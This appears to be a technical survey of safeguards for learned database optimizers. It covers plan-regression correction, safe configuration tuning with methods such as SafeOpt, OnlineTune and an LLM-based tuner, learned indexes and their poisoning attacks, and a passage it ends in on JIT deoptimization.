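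The database checks a new plan after a certain number of runs have finished, so it can miss slow runs that are still going. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (theSQLSith, 2026), a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, describes a server whose processor use jumps from 10 to 100 per cent after a plan change. The check finds no regression because fifteen runs finish in milliseconds. Other runs of the same query are still going after several minutes, and some will time out. The current method can start judging after three runs instead of fifteen, but it has the same bias towards fast runs as the older one. Administrators can turn on a second check that runs five minutes after the plan change and includes the slower runs.

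Restoring an old plan also can't fix a delay that the new plan didn't cause. Microsoft's *force_last_good_plan* gives the example of a query that reads from a remote database, where the network or the other server may be responsible. It suggests reviewing such queries and excluding them individually if forcing a plan has no clear benefit.

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, learns from previous runs of a query and applies further optimizations to later ones. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use history-based optimizations*, a query's use of computing capacity falls from 60 units to 30 on the second run and 20 on the third. BigQuery's rule for failed optimizations is stricter than Oracle's. If an optimization doesn't help, BigQuery withdraws it and, according to *Agentic Future Ready With BigQuery* (Yong and Goel, 2026), never tries it on that query again. A permanent ban prevents the same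 mistake, but it also rules out an optimization that might help after the data changes. Oracle avoids permanent bans for this reason, and the 1,380 overturned verdicts are evidence that a first trial can mislead.

### Bao and the choice of hints

Plan correction responds to plans the optimizer has already chosen, while learned optimizers use past queries to look for better plans. Early learned optimizers tried to replace the existing optimizer entirely. They could beat it on average but made some queries 100 times slower. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) compares replacing the optimizer to a heart transplant and says companies more often find it feasible to fit a "pacemaker", which keeps the existing optimizer and adjusts its settings.

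*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential system of this second kind. Bao can give PostgreSQL's optimizer any of 48 sets of hints that each allow only certain ways of joining tables and reading rows. The optimizer produces a plan for each set. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

To learn, Bao sometimes has to try plans it has little data on. It therefore regularly picks a new prediction model at random from those that fit its past measurements reasonably well. When it has few measurements, these models make different predictions, so Bao tries a variety of plans. As it collects more, the predictions become more alike and Bao settles on the plans that have worked.

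The hints restrict Bao to plans the existing optimizer can produce. Bao relies on every valid set of hints producing a plan with the correct result, so a bad prediction can slow a query down but not change its answer. The slowdown can be large. In PostgreSQL, forbidding nested-loop joins made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. No single set of hints beat the normal optimizer across the whole workload, so Bao chooses hints separately for each query.

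In a test with 5,000 film-database queries on a cloud server, Bao cut the total time from over six hours to just over three. On a smaller server, 99 per cent of queries finished in under 20 seconds each, down from 130. Bao's savings over a commercial database were smaller, about 20 per cent of the cost on the larger server. Marcus and colleagues also added a set of hints that produced plans 100 times slower than the best. Bao selected it once and did not use it again in the two-hour test.

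That one bad choice would have affected a real user, because Bao learns from the queries it is answering. Newer designs still cause regressions, though *RELOAD* (2026) reports up to 2.4 times fewer than Bao on PostgreSQL.

### Microsoft's test before release

Microsoft adapted the idea for SCOPE, an internal system that processes petabytes of data a day on hundreds of thousands of machines. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) explains why Microsoft could not use Bao's method directly. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules, most of which engineers can switch on or off, so there are too many combinations to compare. Learning from live jobs would also risk running plans that waste enormous amounts of computing time. Even if only 1 per cent of jobs got slower, complaints could overwhelm the product team.

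Their system, QO-Advisor, changes at most one rule per job. If the job gets slower, engineers know which rule to examine and can restore the default by removing one hint. It works only on recurring jobs, which make up more than 60 per cent of the total, and prepares its changes in a separate daily process:

1. It finds the rules that could affect a job's plan, about ten on average, and a learned model suggests one to switch.
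2. The optimizer recompiles the job with that change. QO-Advisor drops the suggestion if compilation fails or the estimated cost rises.
3. It runs the remaining candidates in a test environment, within a fixed budget, and compares them with the default plans.
4. A second model uses the amounts of data read and written in that test to predict the change in processor and input/output time. QO-Advisor releases the hint only if it predicts a saving of at least 10 per cent.

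The engineers added the fourth step after finding that jobs often ran slower under plans with lower estimated costs. In a test of 950 jobs, over 40 per cent of those whose estimated cost fell sharply took longer to run. The estimates were still useful for removing very bad plans early. When the engineers stopped using them and switched rules at random, test runs that usually took half a day had not finished after three days.

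With all four steps in place, they tested 70 jobs before release:

| Measure | Change in total | Jobs that got worse | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and input/output time | −14.3% | Under 20% | +15% |
| Time to finish | −8.9% | About 20% | +45% |
| Containers used | −52.8% | Two jobs | +10% |

In the team's earlier work, which switched rules at random and had no validation model, the worst job's processor and input/output time had doubled. Finishing times remained less predictable because the validation model was not designed to improve them. Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021.

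*Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) credits QO-Advisor and a similar system with a "no-regressions" guarantee because they verify a plan before using it. The results for the 70 jobs don't support that description, since one in five took longer even after passing the check. A test can show that a plan was better on one day's data, but the next run may have different data and share its machines with other jobs.

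### What the restrictions give up

Alibaba has since taken a similar approach with MaxCompute, a data warehouse that handles over 40 million queries a day. *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LOAM that trains on past queries, so it doesn't have to experiment on customers' work. LOAM may change six of the 75 available optimizer settings. Engineers chose those six partly because they were unlikely to produce very bad plans. LOAM can also alter the optimizer's estimates of how many rows some steps will produce. Before LOAM goes live in a customer's project, engineers replay a sample of that project's queries in a separate environment and use the results to decide whether it is ready.

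LOAM reduced processor use by up to 30 per cent on production workloads. But Weng and colleagues expect only about 4 per cent of MaxCompute's more than 100,000 projects to gain 10 per cent or more, so Alibaba selects the projects most likely to benefit. The researchers call the 4 per cent estimate conservative and expect more projects to gain if LOAM has more ways to generate plans.

QO-Advisor involves the same trade-off. On a typical day, its hints match only about 5 per cent of the distinct jobs in a workload, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one rule at a time limits how many plans they can improve. They planned to allow several changes at once, which would also make it harder to tell which one had slowed a job down.

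## How can a tuner search for better settings on a live system without trying harmful ones?

A tuner considering a new index can get at least a rough estimate of its effect from the database's optimizer before building it. Tuners that adjust configuration settings, or knobs, can't use the optimizer's cost model this way, so they have to change a setting and measure how the database performs. Some of these trials do harm. In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran two earlier machine-learning tuners on a MySQL database with a steady load. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the settings the tuners tried were worse than the default, and the system hung twice because a tuner had assigned more memory than the machine had.

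A tuner still needs to run trials, because settings interact in ways the manual may not describe. PostgreSQL has one setting for the size of its shared cache and another for the memory that a single sort may use. According to *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (2026), the relationship between these two explains 39 per cent of the variation in performance, and the official documentation doesn't mention it.

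### Searching on a copy

The simplest protection is to search on a copy of the database. *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services* (Van Aken, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this at the French bank Société Générale with a tuning service called OtterTune. The researchers made five copies of the 1.1-terabyte Oracle database behind the bank's internal ticket system. For each new setting, the service replayed the same ten minutes of recorded work, about 230,000 queries. A tuning session tried 150 settings and took three to five days.

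The bank's administrators had already adjusted the database by hand, but the best settings the service found for ten knobs that an administrator had picked still improved the time the database spent on requests by 45 per cent. One of the algorithms found nothing better than the bank's own settings when it tuned twenty knobs that the service had picked itself.

Many trials failed. Oracle failed to start when a memory knob exceeded the machine's memory. It also crashed mid-replay if its cache was too large, because it allocates cache memory gradually and the start-up check misses the problem. Other settings stretched the ten-minute replay to several hours, so the researchers cancelled any replay that passed 45 minutes. They cancelled 1.8 per cent of replays under the most cautious algorithm and 32.4 per cent under random sampling.

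A cancelled replay could also mislead the tuner, because the database had done only part of the work and its short total processing time made the setting look fast. Van Aken and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up the measurements according to the share of transactions completed. For a setting that crashed the database, they recorded a score twice as bad as the worst one so far, which steered the tuner away from similar settings.

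None of these failures reached the bank's employees. But a copy costs money, and its recorded load goes out of date. Zhang, Tan and colleagues applied the best settings from their steady load to one whose mix of transactions gradually changed, and after 75 minutes those settings performed worse than the default. A tuner that works on the live database can adapt to such changes, but its mistakes affect users.

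### A floor under every trial

Safe exploration means choosing trials so that each one is unlikely to do harm. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed an influential method called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful.

The method relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes two predictions for every setting x: the expected performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain that expectation is. The deviation is small near settings the tuner has already measured and larger further away. In the simplest version of the rule, the tuner may try a setting only if

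μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ floor

The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of performance, and β sets how pessimistic it is. In an invented example, a database has an 8 GB cache, and its current speed is scaled to 1. The operators accept speeds no lower than 0.95 and set β to 2.

| Cache size | Predicted speed | Standard deviation | Lower bound | May the tuner try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
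| 16 GB | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| 10 GB | 1.04 | 0.03 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 7 GB | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 | Yes |

The rule excludes the setting with the best prediction because that prediction is too uncertain. It allows 7 GB, which is probably a little slower than the present size, because the loss would be small. The tuner must still choose a permitted setting that is promising or informative, and here 10 GB is the better choice. If 10 GB runs well, the predictions for larger caches become less uncertain, and the one for 16 GB might narrow to 1.10 with a deviation of 0.05. Its lower bound would then rise to 1.00, so the tuner could try 16 GB. In this way, the set of permitted settings expands from those already known to be safe.

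SafeOpt's original rule instead uses the lower bounds at nearby settings to certify that a setting is safe. This requires a limit on how fast performance can change from one setting to the next. If the lower bound at 8 GB is 1.00 and each extra gigabyte can change speed by at most 0.01, every size up to 13 GB meets the floor. That limit is hard to know. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most methods of this kind for depending on an extra critical parameter like this, and for having to divide a continuous range of settings into separate points.

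Two standard deviations per trial still leave some risk. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below the floor, so a tuner that made 400 such trials should expect about nine failures. Sui and colleagues prove something stronger, which covers the whole search: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial ever falls below the floor. For the proof, they make the bound √β_t standard deviations wide at trial t, where

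β_t = 2B + 300 × γ_t × log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how complicated the performance function can be, and γ_t measures how much t trials can reveal about it. The resulting bounds are very wide. With a 5 per cent failure chance and γ_t at only 1, the formula requires more than 360 standard deviations by the hundredth trial. The 10 GB cache would then pass only if its standard deviation were below 0.00025. Narrower bounds may also work, but a tuner that uses two standard deviations doesn't have the proof's guarantee.

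The theorem also guarantees only that the tuner will find the best setting it can reach safely. If a wide band of harmful settings lies between the known safe settings and a much better one, SafeOpt never reaches the better one.

### Where a database breaks the assumptions

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The easiest to meet is that the tuner starts with at least one safe setting, since a running database normally has one.

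Another assumption is that similar settings perform similarly. MySQL's thread_concurrency knob violates it, because 1 allows only one thread to work inside the storage engine at a time, while 0 means no limit. A model that treats 0 and 1 as neighbours would predict almost the same performance for both. Memory knobs also violate the assumption, because performance drops sharply when the machine runs out of memory.

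Measurement errors must also stay within known limits and average out to zero. At Société Générale, measurements of the same settings on the same virtual machine varied by up to a factor of four over six months, probably because other users shared its storage. During a slow spell, every measurement errs in the same direction, so the errors don't average out.

The most important assumption for live tuning is that each setting performs the same way throughout the search. A change in workload breaks this assumption. SafeOpt has difficulty recovering because it never removes a setting from its safe list, and later measurements can't lower a bound that earlier ones established. A cache size that passed at midday would stay on the list even if a nightly report left the server short of memory.

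Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. It very rarely chose an unsafe option, but the function stayed fixed in every test.

### OnlineTune and changing workloads

Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed OnlineTune for databases whose load keeps changing. Every three minutes, it records how many queries are arriving, what kinds they are and how many rows the optimizer expects them to read. It then predicts how a setting will perform under that load, and tries the setting only if the lower bound of that prediction exceeds the performance of the administrators' default settings under the same load. OnlineTune keeps separate models for different kinds of load, so measurements from a period of short transactions don't distort its predictions for long reports.

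The floor is uncertain in this design because nobody can observe how the default would perform while the database is running with a different setting. Zhang, Tan and colleagues assume that operators can measure the default's performance or predict it from past data.

OnlineTune also restricts the region it searches. It tunes 40 knobs, and even ten values for each would give 10^40 combinations, too many to check. Predictions are also more reliable in a small region, because the model has measurements nearby. The search starts close to the best setting found so far, within about 5 per cent of each knob's range. The region doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. If the tuner gets stuck, it searches along a single line through the best setting, which lets it move further without searching the whole space.

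The last protection is a set of rules from database experts. One requires the memory buffers to fit together in the machine's memory, and another sets a minimum for thread_concurrency. The tuner can loosen these rules, which lets it correct bad advice but means that they are not a fixed limit outside its control. If the model repeatedly recommends a setting that a rule forbids, OnlineTune eventually ignores the rule and tries the setting. If such trials are safe often enough, it relaxes the rule permanently. Operators can make a rule harder to override by requiring more conflicts first, which would make sense for the memory limit.

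Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested OnlineTune on a MySQL server in the cloud with three benchmarks whose loads kept changing. Over 400 trials on each, between 22 and 98 per cent of the settings that older tuners chose performed below the floor. OnlineTune made 91 to 99.5 per cent fewer unsafe choices and caused no system failures. Its total performance during tuning was 16 to 22 per cent better than the administrators' default. When the researchers removed the protections one at a time, they found that the model's check prevented many more unsafe trials than the rules, because the rules covered only a small part of what could go wrong.

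Unsafe trials still occurred when the load changed abruptly. In one test, the researchers switched the database back and forth between short transactions and complex analytical queries. After the first switch, OnlineTune tried several settings that were slightly too slow before it found good ones. It adapted faster the next time because it still had the model from the earlier period. OnlineTune chooses each setting based on the load it has just measured, so it can't react to a new load until the next interval. Zhang, Tan and colleagues accept this delay because they argue that real workloads change gradually, but some loads, such as scheduled reports, start abruptly.

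Shorter intervals don't solve the problem. With five-second trials, the measurements varied so much that OnlineTune made more unsafe choices than with one-minute trials.

OnlineTune's caution slowed its search in some cases. On a steady transaction benchmark, it needed 176 trials to come within 10 per cent of the best known result, while a similar but unrestricted tuner needed 74 and eventually found a slightly better setting. On the other two benchmarks, OnlineTune found better settings than that tuner, so a small search region doesn't always lead to a worse result.

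### SysInsight and the cost of the whole search

By 2026, researchers were using language models to choose which settings to try. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SysInsight, which looks for tuning advice in the database's source code. A conventional program-analysis tool first finds the functions that each setting affects. A language model then reads that code and suggests, for example, enlarging the cache if the database spends much of its time looking for free space in it.

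SysInsight turns such suggestions into rules by testing them. One rule is to enlarge the cache by 16 to 50 per cent of the machine's memory when that search for free space takes more than 16 per cent of the sampled running time. Each rule has a confidence score, the share of past cases in which following it improved performance. This rule's score is 0.87, so it failed to help in about one case in eight. SysInsight updates the score after every use.

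The study measures reliability by the number of settings that perform worse than the default and by cumulative gain, which compares all the work done during tuning with what the default would have done in the same time. Cumulative gain matters because a tuner can find an excellent setting but try so many bad ones that the database does less work in total than it would have with the default. If half the trials run at 1.3 times the default speed and half at 0.6 times, the best setting is a 30 per cent improvement, but the database has done 5 per cent less work overall.

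In sessions of 20 trials, SysInsight tried only one setting worse than the default on each of two transaction benchmarks. Its cumulative gain was 413 per cent on one and 24 per cent on the other, while every competing tuner had a net loss on both. On a third benchmark, which used analytical queries, it gained 20 per cent.

These figures come from a test bench and depend heavily on the starting point, MySQL's factory default, which suits very small machines. In Van Aken and colleagues' tests of MySQL 8.0 on the benchmark where SysInsight gained most, setting just two knobs as the manual advises raised throughput from 80 to 1,062 transactions a second, and machine-learning tuners reached at most 1,136. A tuner that only has to beat the factory default therefore has a very low threshold to clear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues expect smaller gains over settings that administrators have already tuned.

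SysInsight relies on rules that worked before to keep tuning safe, instead of calculating a lower bound and blocking the settings that fall below it, as OnlineTune does. When no rule fits the current load, it follows the language model's untested suggestions. SysInsight also needs bad trials to build its rules. The researchers first sampled 100 settings for each workload, though when tuning a workload they left out its data. An operator could run this sampling on test machines, much as Société Générale ran its trials on copies.

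### AgenticDB and the case for a wide search

OnlineTune begins close to a known good setting, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticDB* that narrow limits exclude some of the best settings. Their system lets a language model change nearly all of the database's knobs, including those that require a restart, as well as operating system settings. The model uses measurements such as disk reads and lock waits to identify what is slowing the database, then proposes changes. It revises its diagnosis after seeing the results of each trial.

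On eight combinations of database and benchmark, AgenticDB beat the best competing tuner by an average of 118 per cent, ranging from 5.7 to 338 per cent. For most of the benchmarks, the score was throughput divided by 95th-percentile response time. Tuning operating-system settings added as much as 24 per cent after further database changes had stopped helping.

The results are stronger evidence for letting a tuner choose from many knobs than for giving each knob a wide range. In one PostgreSQL test, AgenticDB gained from knobs that a rival, AgentTune, had not selected. In a MySQL test, AgenticDB chose a 40 GB cache and AgentTune chose 0.125 GB, but AgentTune's permitted range went up to 48 GB, so its poor choice was not due to a narrow range.

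AgenticDB relies on two guardrails instead of narrowing its search. A validator that uses fixed rules and no language model checks every proposal before it takes effect. It rejects nonexistent knobs, values beyond the hardware's limits, known conflicts and settings listed as dangerous. If an approved change fails, a recovery component repairs it or restores the last safe configuration, then confirms that the database is available again.

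In one case, the language model proposed a weaker isolation level for MySQL, which changes what simultaneous transactions can see of each other's work. The validator rejected it in less than a hundredth of a second because it would have changed the meaning of the benchmark. A performance floor would not have caught this, since a weaker isolation level can make a database faster. A floor would also miss risky values of the knob that lets a database confirm a purchase before writing it safely to disk. Yang and colleagues include MySQL's version of that knob among those the language model may adjust when logging is the bottleneck, so the validator blocks its risky values only if someone has put them on its list.

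The validator missed one harmful change, which the recovery component then had to fix. The language model reduced the detail in PostgreSQL's transaction log but left on a feature that needs that detail, so PostgreSQL could not restart. The recovery component read the error log, restored the old value and brought the database back. PostgreSQL's documentation describes this conflict, and Yang and colleagues cite it in their introduction as a typical danger, yet the proposal passed the check. On a live system, users would have had no database until the repair was complete, unless a staged release had confined the change to one machine.

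Yang and colleagues illustrate reliability with three such cases but don't report how often proposals failed. They also ran AgenticDB on a test server, where each transaction benchmark lasted 60 seconds, too short to show how a setting affects a job that runs once a night.

None of these four database studies let its tuner control a system that users depended on. The bank study came closest, using real data and recorded queries. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also ran OnlineTune on a six-hour load from a real application, where it did 39 per cent better than the administrators' default. A few of its early settings did worse than the default, but by less than 10 per cent. OtterTune, the company behind the service in the bank study, says in conference slides that safe tuning in production takes more than machine learning. The other requirements it lists include set times for tuning, explanations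 of each recommendation and limits on individual knobs. AgenticDB's designers want to loosen such limits on knobs.

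## Can a learned index be wrong without returning wrong data?

The tuners described so far choose indexes, plans and settings, and the database then runs ordinary code. A learned index puts a model inside that code. When a program requests a record, the model predicts its location, and the prediction is often slightly off. Designers have several ways to keep these errors from making the database miss records or return the wrong ones, although a bad prediction can still waste time or memory.

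### Predict a position, then search nearby

The usual database index is a B-tree, a tree of sorted pages. Each page directs the search to a narrower range of keys, until the search reaches the only page that could hold the key. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a B-tree already predicts a key's location with a known margin of error, because it finds the page but not the exact place on it. Another kind of model could therefore replace the tree if that model's margin of error were also known.

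In a sorted array of N records, a key's position depends on the share of keys that are no larger than it:

position ≈ F(key) × N

F is the cumulative distribution function of the keys. If order numbers run from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 without gaps, subtracting 1,000,000 from an order number gives its position. Real keys are less regular, so Kraska and colleagues train a model to approximate F. They then run the model on every stored key and record its largest error in each direction.

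Suppose a table holds a million orders and the model's largest recorded error is 100 places. If the model predicts position 500,000 for an order, the database searches the 201 positions from 499,900 to 500,100. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, needs at most 8 comparisons for that range, compared with 20 for the whole table. The search compares stored keys with the requested one, so it finds the right order even if the prediction was 100 places off.

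A single model is rarely that accurate on a large table. Kraska and colleagues use a top model to select one of thousands of smaller models, each with its own recorded error. On the longitudes of about 200 million places, one such index took 82 nanoseconds per lookup, compared with 265 for the fastest B-tree, and was less than an eighth of that B-tree's size. The gains were much smaller for text keys. If a small model's error exceeds a threshold, the system can use a B-tree for that part of the data, so in the worst case the index consists entirely of B-trees.

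The recorded errors cover only keys that are in the table. Suppose a query asks for all orders from a given number up, and no order has that number. If the model's predictions sometimes fall as the keys rise, it might predict position 300,000 when the first matching order is at 500,000. A search limited to 100 places either side would miss that order, and the query would return nearly 200,000 orders with numbers that are too low. Kraska and colleagues suggest either using a model whose predictions never fall as keys rise, or widening the search whenever it ends at the edge of its range.

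### Setting the error limit in advance

The PGM-index reverses the order of these steps. In Ferragina and Vinciguerra's *The PGM-index* (2019), the designer first chooses an error tolerance, ε. The index then divides the keys into ranges and fits a straight line to each, using as many lines as it needs to predict every stored key's position to within ε places. A lookup uses a smaller index of the same kind to find the right line, then searches at most 2ε + 1 positions. If ε is 64, it searches at most 129 positions, which again takes at most 8 comparisons.

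This design needs no fallback B-tree. Irregular data requires more lines, which makes the index larger but doesn't lengthen the final search. The tolerance ε is a compromise, because a small ε needs more lines and a large one means a longer search. Liu (2024), in *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?*, found that these final searches are often the slowest part of a lookup, because the processor has to wait for data from memory.

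Ferragina and Vinciguerra also claimed that their method always uses the fewest possible lines. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (2025) shows that it may use up to one and a half times the minimum. The extra lines make the index larger but don't change its answers, since every line still stays within the tolerance.

### A backup for the keys a model misses

Databases also use Bloom filters, compact structures for checking whether a file might contain a key. A Bloom filter may give a false positive, which leads to a wasted disk read, but never a false negative, which would make the database skip a file that holds the record.

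A trained classifier produces both false positives and false negatives. Kraska and colleagues therefore run it on every stored key when they build the filter, and put the keys it wrongly rejects into an ordinary Bloom filter. If the classifier rejects a key during a lookup, the system checks this backup filter before reporting the key absent.

They tested the method on 1.7 million web addresses used for phishing. The classifier missed 55 per cent of them, but with the backup the system missed none. The two parts together took 1.31 MB, compared with 2.04 MB for an ordinary filter with the same target of 1 per cent false positives. To meet that target, they allowed each part a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent. The backup checks only what the classifier rejects, so the total is 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.5, or just under 1 per cent.

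That rate is less dependable than an ordinary filter's. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) explains that a learned filter's false positive rate depends on which keys people look up. If they start looking up harmless addresses that resemble phishing ones, the rate can rise well above the one measured in testing. In a database, this means more wasted disk reads. A browser that relied on the filter alone would block harmless sites, so it would need to check the full list before blocking a page.

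### Google's design for Bigtable

Searching around the predicted position works well in memory but can be slow on disk. Bigtable, Google's distributed database, reads data in blocks of many records, so every wrong guess could mean fetching another block. In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020) avoid this by using the model to assign each record to a block when they write the file. Lookups then use the same model to find that block.

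The model, f, estimates how many bytes of data come before key k in the file. Dividing by the desired block size, τ, and rounding down gives the block number:

block = floor(f(k) / τ)

In an invented example, a file holds six records of 16 KB each, with keys 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the desired block size is 32 KB. Fitting a straight line to the records' true positions by least squares gives f(k) = 10k, in kilobytes.

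| Key | Data before it (KB) | Model's estimate (KB) | Block under the model | Block if filled two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 64 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 80 | 90 | 2 | 2 |

If Bigtable filled blocks the usual way, with two records each, the model would give the wrong block for keys 3 and 5. Under Google's design, Bigtable writes each record to the block the model predicts, so key 3 goes to block 0, key 5 goes to block 1, and both predictions are correct. The model's error instead makes the blocks uneven, at 48, 32 and 16 KB. For a request for key 7, which does not exist, the model predicts block 2. Bigtable finds only key 9 there and can safely report key 7 missing, because it would have written key 7 to that block.

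A much worse model, f(k) = 3k, would put all six records into block 0. Every lookup would still return the right record, but Bigtable would have to read 96 KB to get 16 KB.

The design requires that the model's estimate never fall as the key rises, because otherwise the blocks would be out of order and Bigtable could not read a range of keys in sequence. It also requires lookups to use exactly the model that laid out the file. This second requirement is easy to meet because Bigtable collects new data in memory and then writes it to read-only files. Each file can have its own model, and later writes do not move its records. The system also stores each block's exact disk location instead of predicting it.

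In Google's tests, the mean time to look up a single row fell by 36 per cent, and throughput rose by 55 per cent. For scans of 100 consecutive rows, the mean time fell by 22 per cent and throughput rose by 28 per cent. These gains came mainly from the learned index's small size. Bigtable's standard index has two levels and may not fit in memory, in which case a lookup has to fetch part of the index before the data.

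Abu-Libdeh and colleagues call the results preliminary. They used five servers with 4 GB of memory each, rows of equal size and random integer keys. A straight line fits such keys well because they are usually spread evenly, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of uneven blocks. Servers with enough memory for the whole standard index would probably gain less. The researchers mention similar early results with other kinds of keys and row sizes but give no figures.

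### Whether learned indexes are in production

Google has published little to suggest that it moved the design into Bigtable's production service. Google Cloud says the first read of a Bloom filter in Bigtable fetches two index blocks and a data block and runs a binary search on all three, which matches the standard index. It attributes later gains in read speed partly to better caching. The abstract of *Twenty years of Bigtable* (Baltieri, Beran and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by the system's engineers, mentions new features and improvements but not learned indexes.

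Vashisth and Kemme (2026), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, write that learned indexes "are not yet used in production systems". *Defining AI-Native Systems* counts them among deployed components, but may be referring to trials like Google's.

Vashisth and Kemme think companies are reluctant to change the core of their storage systems. They therefore keep the file layout of RocksDB, a widely used storage engine, and replace only its indexes. For files on disk, they use a PGM-index to predict which block to read. If the error tolerance covers several neighbouring blocks, the system fetches them all in one disk read. Their system read data up to 2.1 times as fast as earlier research systems that combined learned indexes with this type of storage.

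### What happens when the data keeps changing

Read-only files avoid the hardest problem for learned indexes, which is handling inserts. Inserting one key near the start of a sorted array moves every later key by one place, so recorded error limits soon become invalid. Updatable learned indexes such as ALEX leave gaps for new keys and tune themselves by retraining or splitting parts of the structure as those parts fill up.

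In *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested several such indexes in 124 cases. They used four sets of 200 million keys and varied how many keys each index started with, how they chose those keys and the order in which the rest arrived. Lookup speed varied by up to 84 per cent of its baseline for ALEX and up to 120 per cent for LIPP, both learned indexes, but by less than 10 per cent for the B-tree they tested. In single-threaded tests, the learned indexes were slower than the B-tree in 11 per cent of cases and slower than ART, a faster conventional index, in 44 per cent.

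The worst cases were far worse than these averages suggest. On consecutive integers, the easiest keys to model, an index called DyTIS fell to about 1,500 insertions a second, while the B-tree never fell below 1.3 million. LIPP sometimes used ten times as much space as the data. Adding one extremely large key to ALEX's starting data slowed later lookups in 75 per cent of the cases tested, and by more than half in over 20 per cent of them.

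ALEX's adjustments did not always help. When keys arrived in sorted order, it restructured itself about 272,000 times, more than 500 times as often as when they arrived shuffled, but its lookups were still 49 per cent slower. Luo and colleagues had more success with complete rebuilds. LIPP consistently beat both conventional indexes on lookups when new keys made up less than 10 per cent of the data, so they suggest rebuilding it during quiet hours once new keys reach that share. On difficult data, ALEX did not consistently beat the conventional indexes even when they built it from all the keys at once.

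Some of the programs also failed outright. With 16 threads, the version of ALEX for simultaneous users failed in 68 of the 124 cases, while both conventional indexes finished every one. These were research prototypes, and Luo and colleagues deliberately chose extreme workloads. But the failures matter for correctness because the search is guaranteed to fix a wrong prediction only if the code around the model works. The researchers think that complicated restructuring makes such code hard to write and test.

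### Hostile users

Someone who can add data to a table can also try to make its index slow. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) tested two such attacks on ALEX. Building the index with up to 20 per cent extra keys, chosen to make its model as inaccurate as possible, slowed lookups by at most 3 per cent. Inserting hostile keys while the index was running made lookups of the original keys up to 2.8 times slower. By the end of that test, randomly chosen keys often did as much damage as keys aimed at the index's most crowded parts, so an attacker needs no inside knowledge. Jue did not run the second test on a B-tree, and notes that ordinary data growth can produce similar patterns.

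Keys that an attacker adds before the index is built may do more harm to other designs. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that consistently did more damage than earlier run-time attacks designed for ALEX. Such keys cannot widen the PGM-index's final search, but they can increase the number of lines it needs.

In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found a sequence of insertions that made ALEX's memory use grow exponentially. The insertions crashed a machine with 16 GB of memory within seconds and one with 512 GB in about ten minutes.

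Schuster and colleagues also found that users of a PGM-index could time lookups of their own keys to learn how other people's keys were distributed. The index returned correct answers within its proven time limits, but it still leaked information that access controls should have protected.

### When errors cost only time

A learned index that always returns the right record may still have no limit on how long a lookup takes. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* distinguishes robustness, a limit on performance loss that holds however wrong a prediction is, from smoothness, a limit that depends on the size of the error and may grow indefinitely. The PGM-index's final search is robust because it has a fixed limit. Bigtable's design guarantees the right block, but Abu-Libdeh and colleagues describe no limit on the block's size. Since the files never change, engineers could set a limit by measuring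 a file's blocks before putting it into use and building a standard index if any block were too large.

To keep prediction errors from changing the answer, designers need either a fast, exact check or a layout that makes the prediction true. Comparing a stored key with the requested one is such a check, and so is the single pass over the sorted list in Sha's example. Compilers that guess how a program will behave also use checks to preserve its meaning. The phishing filter can have a backup because its designers know every address on the list. If a model had to judge unlisted addresses, the designers would have no exact record to check it against, and some of its mistakes would reach users as wrong answers.

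## How do compilers act on guesses without changing what a program does?

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers do this before the program runs, but a just-in-time compiler does it while the program is running. It can record what the program has done and produce faster code by assuming the program will keep behaving the same way. Like a learned index, it needs an exact check to catch cases where the assumption is wrong.

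### Returning to slower code

In JavaScript, the expression a + b can add whole numbers, add fractions or join two pieces of text. Code that handles every case is slow. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, starts with this general code and records the kinds of values it encounters. If a function runs often and both values have always been whole numbers, V8 compiles a fast version that only adds whole numbers and puts a check in front of the addition. When the check fails, V8 discards the fast version and continues in the general code, a step called deoptimization.

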